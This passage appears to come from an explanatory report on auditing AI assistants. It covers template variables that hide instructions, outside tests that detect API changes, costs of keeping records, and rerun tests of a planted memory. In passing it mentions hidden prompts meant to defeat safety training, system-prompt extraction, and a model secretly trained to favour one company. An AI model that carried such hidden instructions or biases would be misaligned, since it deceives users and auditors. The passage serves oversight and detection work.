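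How much a developer can hide behind a published template depends on what can be inserted into it. A date field is harmless if the software accepts only dates. But if the email assistant's base prompt contains a line such as "Also follow these rules: {{extra_rules}}", the developer could publish the template, sign it and enter it in a transparency log, then insert any instruction for one customer. Every check on the template would still pass. Conditional sections cause a milder problem. Ten independent on/off switches produce 1,024 possible prompts, and a reader can't tell from the template which one was in force.

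The developer could largely answer the objection by publishing the permitted values of each variable and recording, for every request, the values used and the digest of the assembled text. An auditor could then fill in the template with the recorded values and check that the digest matches. Publishing the template without such a record still lets the public criticize the permanent instructions, but it can't show what text the model received for a particular user.

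### Testing from outside

People without access to the prompt can look for changes in the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some services report for each word fragment. These probabilities can shift when the model or a hidden prompt changes, even if the answer stays the same. The researchers requested a single fragment from 189 services every hour for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details.

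In a controlled comparison, the method had an AUC of 0.915, so it would score a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 92 percent of the time. A test based on exam questions had an AUC of 0.878 and cost $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the method. The false alarm rate matters a great deal for constant monitoring, but AUC doesn't measure it. The study involved roughly 550,000 hourly checks, so one false alarm per 10,000 checks would produce 55 false alarms, more than the 37 suspected changes.

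*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only the text of a service's answers. For each question, the tester gets one answer from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and records the rank of the service's answer. If the two systems are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers cluster near the top or bottom over many questions, the systems differ in some way. The paper includes a case with a hidden system prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. Because the test requires a trusted copy, it suits open-weight models, and the public could not have used it to check Grok's prompt in 2025.

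Both methods can detect a change in the system, but not whether the prompt or the weights caused it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompts among the things that may change, but its mathematical analysis covers only changes to the weights. An auditor can therefore best use outside tests to decide when to ask the provider for its records.

### The costs of keeping and showing records

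Detailed records contain a lot of private information. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the conversation behind each memory for as long as the memory exists. At the property firm, a tenant's email could stay in storage for years because the assistant once took a phone number from it. Keeping these records also conflicts with deletion. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that Claude's users can delete any memory, but removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the log.

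The firm can reduce the conflict by storing the text separately and putting only a digest in the log. An ordinary digest doesn't keep a short note private, because anyone who suspects that the note reads "Helen is away on Fridays" can hash that sentence and compare. A keyed hash prevents such guessing because computing it requires a secret key. Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts each action with a separate key, so the firm could show an auditor three actions out of a thousand. To erase an action, the firm must delete the encrypted text, because it can always derive the key again from its master key.

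Developers also have commercial reasons to keep system prompts secret. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that a prompt may contain know-how that competitors could copy. Developers could publish a keyed digest of the prompt and later show the text only to an auditor or a court, which could confirm that the text had not changed since the digest was published.

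Publishing a prompt can also help attackers by showing them which rules to get around. This is a weak reason to keep it secret, because users can often extract it from the model. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises developers to assume that prompts will not stay private. The firm has a stronger reason to keep its action records secret, because a fraudster who could read them would learn whom the firm pays and which emails Helen approves without much thought.

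### Why the assistant acted

Suppose the firm's record is complete and accurate, and it shows that the false address was in the model's input. The planted memory is then the likely cause, and the investigator can test this by running the same request repeatedly, with and without the memory, on a copy of the mail system that sends nothing. If the assistant chose the wrong address in 46 of 50 runs with the memory and in none of 50 without it (invented figures), the memory was almost certainly the cause. If the numbers were 46 and 44, the investigator would have to look for another cause. The test needs the same model version, which the AI company may have retired by then.

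Rerunning one request explains only one action. The agent's effective goals also include what it would do in situations that have not yet come up, which depends on the model's weights as well as the text it reads. A model secretly trained to favour one boiler company could have an approved prompt, unchanged tools and no planted memories. An auditor with every word the model read would still have to test its behaviour, for example by asking it to compare the same quotes many times with the companies' names swapped.
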